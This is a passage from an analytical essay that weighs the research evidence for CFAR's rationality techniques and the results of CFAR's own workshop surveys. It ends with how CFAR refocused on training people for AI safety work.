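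Publication bias may also have raised some of the averages. Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals, so published studies tend to show larger effects than all the studies together. Breitwieser and Reinelt found signs of this and tried several ways to correct for it. One method lowered their estimate from 0.31 to 0.15, while others gave between 0.35 and 0.39. Dropping the outliers produced 0.18, but dropping the studies with the most serious design flaws raised the estimate to 0.47. The plans probably helped, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. For healthy eating in general, Melum and Martiny-Huenger cite an earlier estimate of 0.26 that fell to 0.12 after correction. They found no strong sign of publication bias in their own twelve comparisons, though twelve is too few to rule it out.

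Most of the children's studies measured results within a day. The diet studies followed people for one week to two years, and all relied on participants' own reports. Participants who made plans reported eating 0.29 of a portion (roughly 23 grams) more per day than the control groups.

Keller and colleagues answer such worries with three field trials. In the largest, which covered about 30,000 people eligible for bowel cancer screening, health records showed that planning raised the odds of taking the test by 17%. If half would have taken it anyway, planning would raise the share to 54%, equivalent to an effect size of only about 0.09. A health service might welcome that gain, since a planning prompt costs almost nothing, but no individual would notice it.

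The other two trials are more impressive. Teenage women from deprived backgrounds who made plans about contraception had 42% fewer pregnancies over two years. Among 6,155 adolescents followed for four years, planning reduced the number who had ever smoked by 6.5%, although the programme also included anti-smoking messages. Two of the three people who chose these examples had spent much of their careers on the technique.

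*The limits of simple implementation intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment that would be most useful to Ruth, the office worker who kept quitting gyms. The researchers asked 438 members of a private gym in the American Midwest to choose days and times for their workouts over the next two weeks, and offered them calendar invitations. They asked another 439 members only to recall their workouts from the previous two weeks. According to the gym's check-in records, the planners came 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. The difference is too small to show that planning reduced visits, but the results make it unlikely that planning increased them by more than 2%.

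The members took the planning exercise seriously. They were more likely to come on a day they had chosen than on other days, and most believed planning helped. If the researchers had asked for opinions instead of checking attendance records, they might well have concluded that planning worked.

Carrera and colleagues suggest that a planned gym visit on Tuesday may replace an unplanned one on Wednesday. They contrast exercise with one-off actions such as getting a flu jab, for which planning prompts have worked in large trials. However, one team found that prompts for flu jabs helped only at clinics that offered the jab on a single day.

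The gym experiment is weaker evidence against CFAR's version of the technique. By Melum and Martiny-Huenger's strict definition, "Thursday at six" isn't an if-then plan, because a person doesn't see or feel a time of day. Ruth's plan to put her gym bag on the desk when she shuts her laptop does qualify. The result therefore counts more against her calendar entries than against her plan for the bag. Still, the diet studies used the strict form and found only a small benefit.

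Other recent trials have had mixed or disappointing results. Rzepka and colleagues gave a planning prompt to students in four large trials of online courses and found no significant gain in completion overall, though completion rose by 19% in one course. In *Effects of Information Length and Implementation Intentions on Adherence to Weight Management*, people who made if-then plans followed their chosen strategy 71% of the time, compared with 72% for people who only received tips on using it.

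Some of CFAR's additions have experimental support. In the 2024 review, plans worked better when people rehearsed them and were strongly motivated to reach the goal, which fits Sabien's advice to rehearse a new plan. Keller and colleagues also describe early experiments in which people planned to stop and think when a certain situation arose, and then relied less on impulse and habit. Those plans resemble CFAR's small plans to look at the stairs or notice a thought. But the average effect of trigger-action plans is small or moderate and varies considerably between uses, so a label meant for large, reliable effects does not fit them well.

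### Premortems and murphyjitsu

Murphyjitsu has much less research behind it. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in their 1989 study of prospective hindsight that people gave about 30% more reasons for a future event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the researchers counted the reasons without judging how good they were, so the extra reasons may have been poor.

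In a 2007 article on premortems, Gary Klein described the result as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly, which is a stronger claim than the original experiment supports. Others have repeated it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping a clinic's patients stop smoking, describes the result as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which the experiment does not support either.

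Collins describes two later experiments that compared the premortem with other ways of checking a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the students never carried out the plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether their confidence had become more accurate.

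In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff tested 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a project to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more high-quality risks than brainstorming teams, suggested better changes, and were more likely to spot dangers that the real project's team had missed. This is the best evidence that the technique improves the content of people's answers. But 101 people make only about twenty teams, and engineers looking for flaws in a torpedo have expertise that Ruth may lack about her own motives.

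*Problems with Premortems* (2021), a research poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, comes closer to CFAR's use of the method. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, solved anagrams, or set themselves a health goal. Some imagined failing and explained why, while others imagined success or an unspecified outcome, or did no such exercise.

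Imagining failure made people less confident, as supporters of the technique would hope, but it also made them more likely to blame bad luck, the weather or other things they couldn't control. The groups did not differ in how much they did to improve their results.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied 68 people in ten teams of game developers, who held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many teams worried that their game was too complex, but few simplified it, which shows that people can identify a risk without changing their plan to address it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the premortems helped.

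Murphyjitsu may do better here, because users have to revise the plan after each imagined failure. Nobody has tested whether it does, or whether surprise is a good signal for when to stop revising.

### Training in judgement and forecasting

Yudkowsky thought in 2009 that psychologists' training against bias was much too short. Researchers have since shown that a short course can do more than he might have expected.

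In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single training session, either an instructional video or a computer game in which players made judgements, learned which biases they had shown, and practised avoiding them. One experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The other covered three more, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

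The games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both points. These effects were medium to large and lasted well, but the researchers measured them with questions designed to reveal the same biases the training had described. A person can learn to recognise such questions and still fall for the bias at work, where nothing prompts them to look for it.

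Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed that objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave the training against confirmation bias to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also had to decide, in a business case, whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was connected to the training.

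Students' timetables determined whether they took the training before or after the case. Those who had already taken it were 29% less likely to choose to race, the worse option. This is good evidence that a lesson can carry over to a decision that looks different and comes without a reminder. However, the study tested only one bias in one classroom decision, and timetables are slightly less reliable than random assignment because students with different schedules may differ in other ways.

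Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence for anything like CFAR's calibration classes. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency paid for tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) compared trained forecasters with untrained ones. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to adjust their forecasts as news came in.

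The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome:

score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

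In each of the four years, trained forecasters scored between 6% and 11% better than untrained ones. That would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest but remarkable for less than an hour of training, and it appeared in forecasts about real events over many months.

But the tournaments had conditions that are rare in everyday life. Each question had a clear answer by a fixed date, and forecasters practised constantly and saw their scores. Ruth's question about whether she would be happier in another job has no such answer, and she will make few decisions of that kind in her life. The training also resembles CFAR's older lessons on probability more than the emotional techniques its instructors later turned to.

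### Techniques without a controlled test

No published experiment has compared double crux, goal factoring, internal double crux, resolve cycles or Hamming questions with an alternative. These techniques may work, but the case for them depends on their logic, their resemblance to other methods, and users' reports.

Double crux would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could recruit two hundred pairs of people who disagree about a question whose answer will soon be known, teach half the pairs the method, and give the other half the same amount of time for ordinary discussion. They could then see whether the trained pairs moved closer together and, more importantly, closer to the truth. Pairs might well agree more without being more accurate, because one persuasive partner can talk the other into a mistake.

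Internal double crux is harder to test because nobody else can say how a person's inner conflict should end. Researchers could still follow people for a year and record how often they kept to their decisions, regretted them or reopened the question. They would need a comparison group that spent the same time writing about the conflict in an ordinary way, because writing about a problem may help by itself. For goal factoring, researchers could check after six months whether people who replaced an activity still met the goals they had listed.

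### From single techniques to a whole workshop

Even if every class at a workshop had an experiment behind it as good as the forecasting studies, an applicant couldn't conclude that the workshop would improve her life. She would also need to recognise when a technique applies, remember to use it, and use it on problems unlike those in the experiment.

Psychologists call this carrying over of a skill "transfer", and they have known for more than a century that it is often weaker than hoped. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved much less at estimating other shapes. The jump is larger for Ruth, who might learn at a workshop to ask for base rates when she forecasts an election but never think to ask how many people who leave firms like hers are glad they did.

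Workshops also give participants little time to practice each technique. They cover more than a dozen in four and a half days, and participants then return to busy lives, whereas forecasters in a tournament used the same few lessons repeatedly for months. If trigger-action plans have an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for as long as people use them, and a third of participants still use them a year later, the average effect across all participants is then only 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups, but by Salamon's count CFAR taught fewer than two thousand people in total in its first eight years.

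The opposite argument is that the techniques may do more together than separately. Each has a gap that another could fill. Trigger-action plans can't help Ruth decide whether the gym is worth her time, but goal factoring might. People who held premortems often did nothing about the dangers they found, and if-then plans could help them act. A participant who gets nothing from twelve techniques may also find that the thirteenth works well for her, and testing the techniques one at a time on random volunteers wouldn't reveal this.

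There is some evidence that techniques work better in combination. Keller and colleagues recommend combining mental contrasting with if-then plans. People imagine reaching a goal, identify the main obstacle in themselves or their lives, and plan what to do when it appears. In a 2010 study of people trying to cut down on unhealthy snacks, the combination worked better than either part alone. It closely resembles a round of murphyjitsu followed by a trigger-action plan. In the forecasting tournaments, training and teamwork each improved accuracy, so it is reasonable to think that the benefits of lessons and good company can add up.

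But a combination of two closely matched steps is very different from a four-day course with more than a dozen classes. Techniques can also interfere with each other. Carrera and colleagues mention an earlier exercise trial in which planning prompts came with other measures that may have cancelled their effect. A workshop participant who has just learned to take every reluctance seriously may use that lesson to excuse dropping the plan she made the day before. To pick the techniques that suit them, people must also be able to tell which ones work, and most of the gym members could not.

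The case for teaching the techniques together is therefore plausible, but experiments on single techniques can't confirm it or rule it out. Testing it would require randomly assigning applicants to a whole workshop or a waiting list, then comparing the two groups long after the workshop.

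## What CFAR's own studies found

CFAR ran one very small experiment of that kind. In the summer of 2012 its staff randomly selected 15 of 32 applicants for places at the trial camps and used the other 17 as a control group. CFAR surveyed both groups beforehand and again about a year later, and had them ask friends to fill in a survey about them.

### The randomised trial of 2012

Salamon and three colleagues summarised the results in *Why CFAR?* (2013), a fundraising post. After a year, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly gone up. On two short questionnaires, however, the people CFAR admitted rated themselves as calmer under stress (p = 0.002) and more capable of solving problems (self-efficacy, p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance if the workshop did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value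 is below 0.05.

The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. With groups of 15 and 17, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is √(1/15 + 1/17), or about 0.35 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times that error, or about one standard deviation. An effect that size would put the average participant above 84% of the people who didn't attend. If the true effect was a more realistic 0.3 standard deviations, the trial had about a one in eight chance of detecting it. CFAR could have improved the odds by adjusting for each person's answers to the first survey, but it would probably still have needed an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations.

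So the flat results for income, happiness and exercise count against a dramatic transformation and say little about a modest gain.

The two positive results are also shaky because CFAR measured many outcomes. The post mentions a much larger number of negative results without saying how many. If there were forty unrelated outcomes and the workshop affected none of them, there would still be about a 25% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.007, and an 8% chance of one as low as 0.002. The result for calmness is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the one for self-efficacy. Both results probably exaggerate the benefit, because in a simple comparison of groups this small, only a difference of about 0.7 or more is statistically significant. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR's research associate Dan Keys, reports that the same two traits rose by only 0.13 and 0.16 in a later survey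 of a larger group.

In the 2013 post, CFAR promised to publish details on its blog soon. Two years later, a member of an earlier control group complained that the details had still not appeared, and trusted CFAR's newer data less as a result. Keys replied that the staff had thought the trial too small to be informative, and that not writing it up had been a mistake. He again promised to post the numbers. The public record still seems to consist of one paragraph in the 2013 post and a few remarks in the 2015 study.

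Some donors worried that the results seemed to matter little to CFAR. One asked whether any trial result could persuade the staff to shut down. Another thought it strange to measure income, happiness and exercise without expecting them to rise. The staff answered that they had asked a few people many questions to find out which ideas deserved a proper test later. That is a sensible way to use a pilot if the proper test follows. In 2013 CFAR planned another randomised trial "soon, funding permitting", and a year later it expected to run one in 2015. When Keys listed all of CFAR's before-and-after surveys in December 2015, the list did not include a second trial.

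### The LessWrong census of 2013

CFAR's next evidence came from a survey of LessWrong's readers. Keys published the results in January 2014, under the name Dan from CFAR, in *Practical benefits of rationality LW census*. About 1,400 people responded, of whom about 100 had been to a full workshop. Of those alumni, 44% chose the most favourable answer, that their lives were much better than they would have been without the rationality community, compared with 15% of all respondents.

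Alumni also said they found a helpful new technique every 81 days on average, compared with every 154 days for other readers. They seemed to find more because they tried more, since the share of techniques that worked was no higher for them than for other readers.

But alumni differed from other readers in many ways besides having attended. Dan from CFAR points out that people who like trying things, and those who had already gained most from the website, may be more likely to sign up for a workshop. The question about a better life also covered much more than rationality, and the most favourable answer was even more common among people who had found a romantic partner through LessWrong (61%). A reader added that anyone whose life the community had made worse would probably have left and never seen the survey.

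The 2015 study later made it possible to check some of this. In the census, alumni scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than other readers on "growth mindset", the belief that people can change important things about themselves. This is probably because people who already held that belief were more likely to attend, not because the workshop changed their minds. When CFAR surveyed new participants before they arrived, they already averaged 3.04 on the four-point scale, higher than the census alumni's 2.86, and their scores had hardly changed a year later.

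New participants were already finding a useful technique every 98 days before their workshop, compared with every 154 days for ordinary readers. A good part of the gap in the census must therefore have come from the kind of person who attends.

### The 2015 study

From February 2014 to April 2015, CFAR asked everyone who came to a four-day workshop to fill in a survey about a week beforehand. Of the 196 people who did, 135 completed a second survey, on average 361 days after the first. Their average age was about 27. The study had no control group.

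Keys tabulated 24 outcomes, 13 of which improved significantly. Positive numbers in the table are improvements, measured in standard deviations of the pre-workshop answers.

| Area | Significant improvement | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; satisfaction with life 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
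| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; self-efficacy 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; growth mindset 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
| Behaviour | Emotions help more than they hinder 0.41; finding useful techniques 0.34 | A reasoning puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Approach to projects 0.45; motivation at work 0.24 | Efficiency at work 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

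If nothing had changed, about one of the 24 results would have come out significant by chance. Participants' answers clearly did change, and 22 of the 24 results moved in the right direction. Keys left out eight questions that CFAR had added or dropped during the study, too few to overturn that pattern.

The largest improvement was in how people approached projects. CFAR asked how regularly they planned specific tasks, planned for obstacles, looked for others who had tried something similar, and finished what they had decided to do. A year after the workshop, the average participant would have ranked above about 67% of participants before it. Planning for obstacles, which the classes covered most directly, improved more than the other three habits.

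The time between finding one useful technique and the next fell from 98 days to 59. People heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried them more often, and the share that worked rose from 31% to 39%.

The smaller rise in satisfaction with romantic life came mainly from more people having partners, 67% compared with 58% the year before. People in relationships were no happier with them than those in relationships had been a year earlier, and single people were only slightly happier being single. A workshop might help someone find a partner by making them more confident or introducing them to new people, but many people in their twenties find partners in any given year.

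Income and hours worked, which were among the most factual questions in the survey, didn't change. Leaving out the students made no difference to the income result. But a year is a short time in which to get a raise, and Keys doubted whether longer hours would even be an improvement. The results for social life are more surprising. Salamon's *What's going on at CFAR* (2025) lists friendships first among the workshops' good signs, and the staff designed the workshops partly to help people make friends. Yet a year later, participants were not significantly more satisfied with their friendships and did not have significantly more people to confide in or stay with. The estimates are slightly positive, so a small gain is still possible.

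The five largest improvements in the table were on questions CFAR had written itself. The largest improvement on a standard psychological scale was 0.24, for conscientiousness. CFAR's questions may have been a better measure of what the workshops taught, since no standard scale covers how often people find useful techniques. Or they may have made it easier for participants to see which answer CFAR hoped for.

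### What CFAR could not measure about reasoning

The 2015 survey tested whether CFAR had taught people to think more clearly, using measures of calibration, anchoring, framing effects and disjunctive reasoning. A framing effect is a change in someone's choice when the same options are presented differently. CFAR found no significant improvement on any of these measures, but the test was too weak for this result to mean much.

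People might do better on a question the second time simply because they remembered it, so CFAR gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This reasonable precaution removed the practice effect, but it caused part of the trouble because CFAR could not compare a person's answers to the same question before and after the workshop.

The participants as a whole showed no significant bias in calibration, anchoring or framing to begin with. They may have been less biased than most people, or the questions may have been poor at detecting bias in such a small group. Either way, CFAR could hardly show a reduction in these biases without first detecting them.

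The survey tested disjunctive reasoning with a well-known puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married.

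The share who got this right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards. With roughly sixty people in each group, CFAR had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least about 25 percentage points, so the nine-point increase could be a real gain or luck.

CFAR had tried other measures. In 2012 the staff interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and rated their reasoning, but the ratings were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR gave up on the interviews before the follow-up. It also gave people at a LessWrong meetup some standard tests of rational thinking by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, but they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement.

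Forecasting would have avoided this problem, since nobody gets close to a perfect score on predicting world events. In 2013 the staff were excited about the forecasting tournaments and hoped to use them to get ratings, but the 2015 survey included no forecasting. Keys states that the study did not focus on participants' impact on the world or the accuracy of their beliefs. CFAR's best study is therefore mostly about instrumental rationality, and it leaves open whether the workshops made anyone a better judge of difficult questions such as the risk from AI.

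### Whether the workshop caused the changes

Keys discusses four reasons why the improvements might be exaggerated or have nothing to do with the workshop. He is unusually frank for someone reporting on his own organisation's product, though he answers some of these objections better than others.

Keys first addresses the concern that people may report whatever sounds best, especially after spending thousands of dollars on a course. He replies that the same people answered both times, so a general habit of flattering oneself should mostly cancel out. They also had a reason to look good the first time, because they were about to meet the people who would read their answers. Several of the scales also have support from other research. For example, people who score high on the happiness scale tend to seem happy to their friends.

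These are good replies for happiness and conscientiousness, but they don't work when the course changes people's opinion of what a good survey answer is. Someone who has just learned to plan for obstacles knows they ought to do it, and may notice and remember every time they do. Keys concedes this about planning for obstacles and about seeing one's emotions as helpful. He advises readers to put less weight on both, which belong to the two largest effects in his study. There is good reason to follow his advice, because the gym members believed that planning had helped them when the attendance records showed it had not.

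Reports from friends would have helped here, because friends have less reason than participants to justify the fee, though they can be biased too, since they usually know about the workshop. CFAR had sent surveys to two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year after it. In December 2015 the last answers were coming in, and Keys expected to publish the results within a few weeks, but they don't seem to have appeared.

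Attrition is a smaller worry. Of the 196 people who took the first survey, 61 never completed the second, and they may have benefited less than those who did. Keys works out what would follow if none of them had changed at all. Each effect would then shrink to 69% of its size:

| Outcome | Reported effect | If the 61 did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to projects | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Emotions as a help | 0.41 | 0.28 |
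| Satisfaction with work | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Happiness | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Keys thinks this is too pessimistic, but he adds that it isn't the worst case, because some of the missing people may have got worse. But to wipe out the improvement in how people approached projects, the missing 61 would have had to decline by a full standard deviation on average, which is hard to believe. To wipe out the improvement in happiness, they would have had to decline by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

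He also checked whether people who answered late, after several reminders, had improved less than people who answered promptly. The first tenth to reply had improved far more than the rest, but after that, improvement was nearly the same however late people replied. Extending this trend to the people who never replied lowered the overall effect only from 0.54 to 0.51. (These two figures combine twelve outcomes on a different scale, so they can't be compared with the numbers in the tables.) CFAR then followed up with people from the last two workshops who hadn't replied, raising the response rate from 77% to 88%, and the average improvement for those workshops was also 0.54. This second check is weaker than it looks because it added only about five people. Still, attrition probably explains at most a modest part of the gains.

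The possibility that participants would have improved anyway is harder to rule out. Keys cites surveys in which happiness, life satisfaction and emotional stability do not rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness rises in them by only about 0.03 a year, compared with 0.24 in his study. But these are averages for the general public. People who sign up for a rationality workshop have already decided to change something, and some would have found another way to do it.

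Keys replies that if participants had been steadily improving on their own, those who waited longer between surveys should have improved more. The interval ranged from 190 to 564 days, and those who waited longer had not improved more. This is good evidence against slow, steady growth, but it doesn't rule out a burst of improvement soon after someone decides to change. Either a burst that ended within six months or a lasting benefit from the workshop would look the same after six months as after eighteen.

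The last danger is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose Ruth usually rates her satisfaction with work at five out of seven, but rates it at three during a miserable spring, when she is most likely to apply for a workshop. A year later she is back at five, as she would have been without the workshop, and the survey records an improvement of two points.

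Keys answers that people might just as easily come at a high point, when they feel ambitious, and that many sign up months in advance, so a bad mood has time to pass. He also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, on a scale from −10 to 10. Five replied, with scores of +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2.

This is his weakest argument. The five disagreed even about the direction, and if participants arrived only about a third of a standard deviation below their usual satisfaction with work, a return to their usual level would explain the whole gain. People are also most likely to apply because of work or feeling stuck, and these areas showed the largest gains in well-being, while social life barely changed. A real benefit could produce this pattern too, because most participants practised the techniques on productivity problems.

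Keys concludes that growth over time is relatively unlikely to be the main explanation. That seems right for slow growth, but his data can't separate the workshop's effect from what would have happened anyway to people who apply in a bad year or have just resolved to change.

### The argument over control groups

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, by a participant in the Texas workshop of January 2026, compares the gain of 0.36 in satisfaction with work to the effect of antidepressants, which is about 0.3, and calls the result impressive. A commenter objected that the figure for antidepressants is how much more patients improve on the drug than on a placebo, and the participant agreed. Patients on a placebo often improve a good deal too, and the trials subtract that improvement, but nothing has been subtracted from CFAR's 0.36.

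Keys left out a randomised control group because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. Readers on LessWrong suggested easier options, such as surveying people who had wanted to come but couldn't make the dates, but Keys thought there were too few of them. He had also considered using LessWrong readers, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants as a comparison group, but decided against all of them for this study. He asked one critic whether such a group would have made much difference to the critic's confidence. The critic replied that people interested in CFAR would probably be good enough, since they might improve themselves by other means, but that it would depend on how similar the groups were at the start.

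A randomised waiting list might have been more practical than Keys suggested. By his own account, many participants signed up months ahead, and CFAR had just shortened its follow-up from a year to six months, which would have halved the control group's wait. The required sample was also within reach. Comparing final scores alone, CFAR would have needed about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Adjusting for the first survey would cut this to about 180 if people's answers to the two surveys correlate at about 0.7, which is roughly what Keys's figures imply for happiness and for the questions about projects. Keys already had 135. The main difficulty would have been turning away half of the applicants for six months when CFAR depended on their fees.

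A waiting list still wouldn't stop alumni from giving the answers they had learned to admire. Medical researchers deal with that problem by giving the control group a placebo, and the reader who suggested a workshop of platitudes in 2013 had the same idea. Someone objected that the platitudes might do people good, because some only need encouragement. The reader expected gains in both groups for that reason, and wanted to know whether CFAR's course would produce more. The reader admitted that a fake workshop would be hard to disguise, since many participants had read LessWrong, but thought it could be done. Keys thought a placebo wasn't feasible for a course as intensive as CFAR's.

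The Texas participant suggests a better comparison, between the workshop and another enjoyable gathering of the same sort of people, such as a rationalist meetup. This would show, without deceiving anyone, whether the classes add anything to the effect of spending time with those people.

Comparing attendees with people on a waiting list would show whether the workshop leaves people better off. Someone deciding whether to pay for it mostly wants to know that, and doesn't much care whether the benefit comes from a class or a new friend. Keys deliberately counted friendships and changes in self-image among the workshop's effects. Comparing attendees with people at a rival gathering is the more important test of CFAR's claim to have found techniques worth teaching. By Yudkowsky's standards for an experiment, rough self-ratings would be good enough for either comparison, but only with a fair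 comparison group.

### Data since 2015

CFAR kept collecting surveys. Keys planned to add the participants of June and November 2015 to his results, and some years later he was analysing a couple more years of data in one batch, because a single workshop has too few people to tell a real change from noise. Those results don't seem to have been published. In its 2017 impact report, CFAR dropped the personality measures and instead examined what alumni were doing about existential risk and other causes.

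Four workshops took place in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. In *2022 Czech Workshops*, Kingsley (2025) calls them successful and reports that participants and staff learned a lot, but gives no figures. In *Help needed crafting a better CFAR follow up survey*, kotrfa, an organiser of the survey, asked LessWrong readers to improve its questions and raised the idea of extending it to all alumni if the response was good. He hoped to publish the results if he had time, but they don't appear to be public.

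CFAR has offered only general impressions of the new workshops. Its *June 2025 experimental miniworkshop* calls that short trial run "a good learning experience", and CFAR wrote that the November workshop "went quite well". Salamon gives slightly more detail about the November exit surveys, in which participants rated an activity called Questing above all the others. In this session of three and a half hours, they took turns working on a problem of their choice while a partner helped. She was encouraged that many instructors enjoyed reading the surveys, which had not always been the case.

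CFAR's participants were nearly always pleased with the workshops. In 2013 they gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 when CFAR asked whether they were glad they had come. CFAR also asked twenty randomly chosen alumni the same question three to eighteen months after their workshops, and the eighteen who replied averaged 9.6. Exit surveys are useful for deciding which classes to keep, but scores this high leave almost no room for a better workshop to score higher.

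A follow-up like the one in 2015 could hardly have appeared yet, because the November 2025 participants passed the one-year mark only in November 2026 and those from Texas will reach it in January 2027. Two workshops of about twenty-five people would also be too few for a good trial. Salamon doesn't promise a trial, and writes that CFAR likes data but randomised trials haven't verified most of what it teaches. She lists "maximum data-backedness" among the principles that readers might wrongly expect CFAR to have.

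## How the workshops recruited and prepared people for AI safety

CFAR's surveys were about participants' own lives, but Salamon and others who built CFAR also wanted to find and train people who could help prevent an AI disaster. Until December 2016 CFAR called itself cause-neutral, meaning it had not committed to any one problem as the most important, but by then it was already running programmes for future AI safety researchers.

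### Why AI risk seemed to call for better reasoners

Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that campaigning to make people take the danger of AI seriously would achieve little. Nobody knew how to make a very powerful AI safe, so the work was still research, and nobody had "copyable opinions that will get us there". A thousand students who repeated CFAR's current views would be no nearer a solution. She thought that AI safety was held back less by a shortage of supporters than by poor "collective epistemology", meaning how people work out together what is true.

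AI safety researchers also have little chance to learn from mistakes, because someone with a bad plan for controlling superhuman AI might discover the flaw too late to try another. In December 2019 Salamon told LessWrong readers that the further ahead people have to look, the less they can rely on tradition or trial and error, and the more they need good reasoning. Newcomers couldn't simply follow the experts either. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), Shlegeris warned that at least half the experts would think any given research direction misguided.

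Another reason Salamon wanted to prepare people was that the subject upset them. In her experience, taking it seriously was often more disorienting than losing a childhood religion. Some people wondered whether they could still spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary moral rules applied when so much was at stake. Others went to the beach with friends to avoid burning out and found that the conversation no longer meant anything to them. She regarded these as mistakes that people could get over with help. The staff joked about renaming CFAR the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios".

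These arguments support the need for careful thinkers in AI safety more strongly than they support sending those thinkers to CFAR. One sceptic on LessWrong argued that anyone who knows enough about AI to affect its safety has already shown that they can think, and that knowledge of a subject matters far more than general reasoning skill. The sceptic added that if the field lacked philosophy, AI researchers could work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics. Someone replied that AI researchers have a motive to dismiss the danger, because admitting it would cast doubt on their own work. The sceptic answered that AI safety researchers have a motive to exaggerate it, because without it each would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both were right about the motives, so people on each side have reason to check their own thinking, but also to be wary of a course run by the other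 side.

Another commenter retold Daniel Kahneman's story about a team he had assembled to write a textbook on judgement. Its members expected to finish in about two years, although one of them knew that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years. They carried on anyway and took eight. The commenter argued that experts don't automatically apply what they know, so even brilliant AI researchers might need training. But this team was writing about judgement at the time, so the story suggests just as strongly that people can know a good deal about biases without escaping them.

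### The announcement of December 2016

Salamon announced that CFAR would now try to improve thinking among the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. These were AI students, researchers and project managers who cared about the problem; effective altruists who were choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who would work on how thinking succeeds in a field as confusing as AI safety. She believed that helping these people would do the most for humanity's chances of survival per dollar CFAR spent. She asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or "be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who also had bad rationality skills".

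She promised that CFAR would teach general thinking skills rather than its own opinions about AI. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts, and contrasted it with "signal boosting", or spreading a message.

Jonah Sinick, a commenter, pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost it. He also thought it a poor measure for unlikely events. If an event happens after one person gave it a 50% chance and another gave it 40%, their scores are 0.25 and 0.36, a gap of 0.11. If they had instead given it one chance in a hundred and one in a million, their scores would be about 0.98 and 1.00, a gap of only 0.02, even though the second forecast was far more wrong. He preferred a logarithmic score, which penalises the one-in-a-million forecast about three times as heavily as the 1% forecast. This matters for AI risk,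 where people may disagree by margins that large. The larger problem with the slogan was that CFAR's 2015 survey hadn't tested anyone's forecasting.

The public workshops would continue. Salamon said that a varied community of rationalists improved the techniques and kept them honest, and that CFAR depended on workshop fees for part of its budget.

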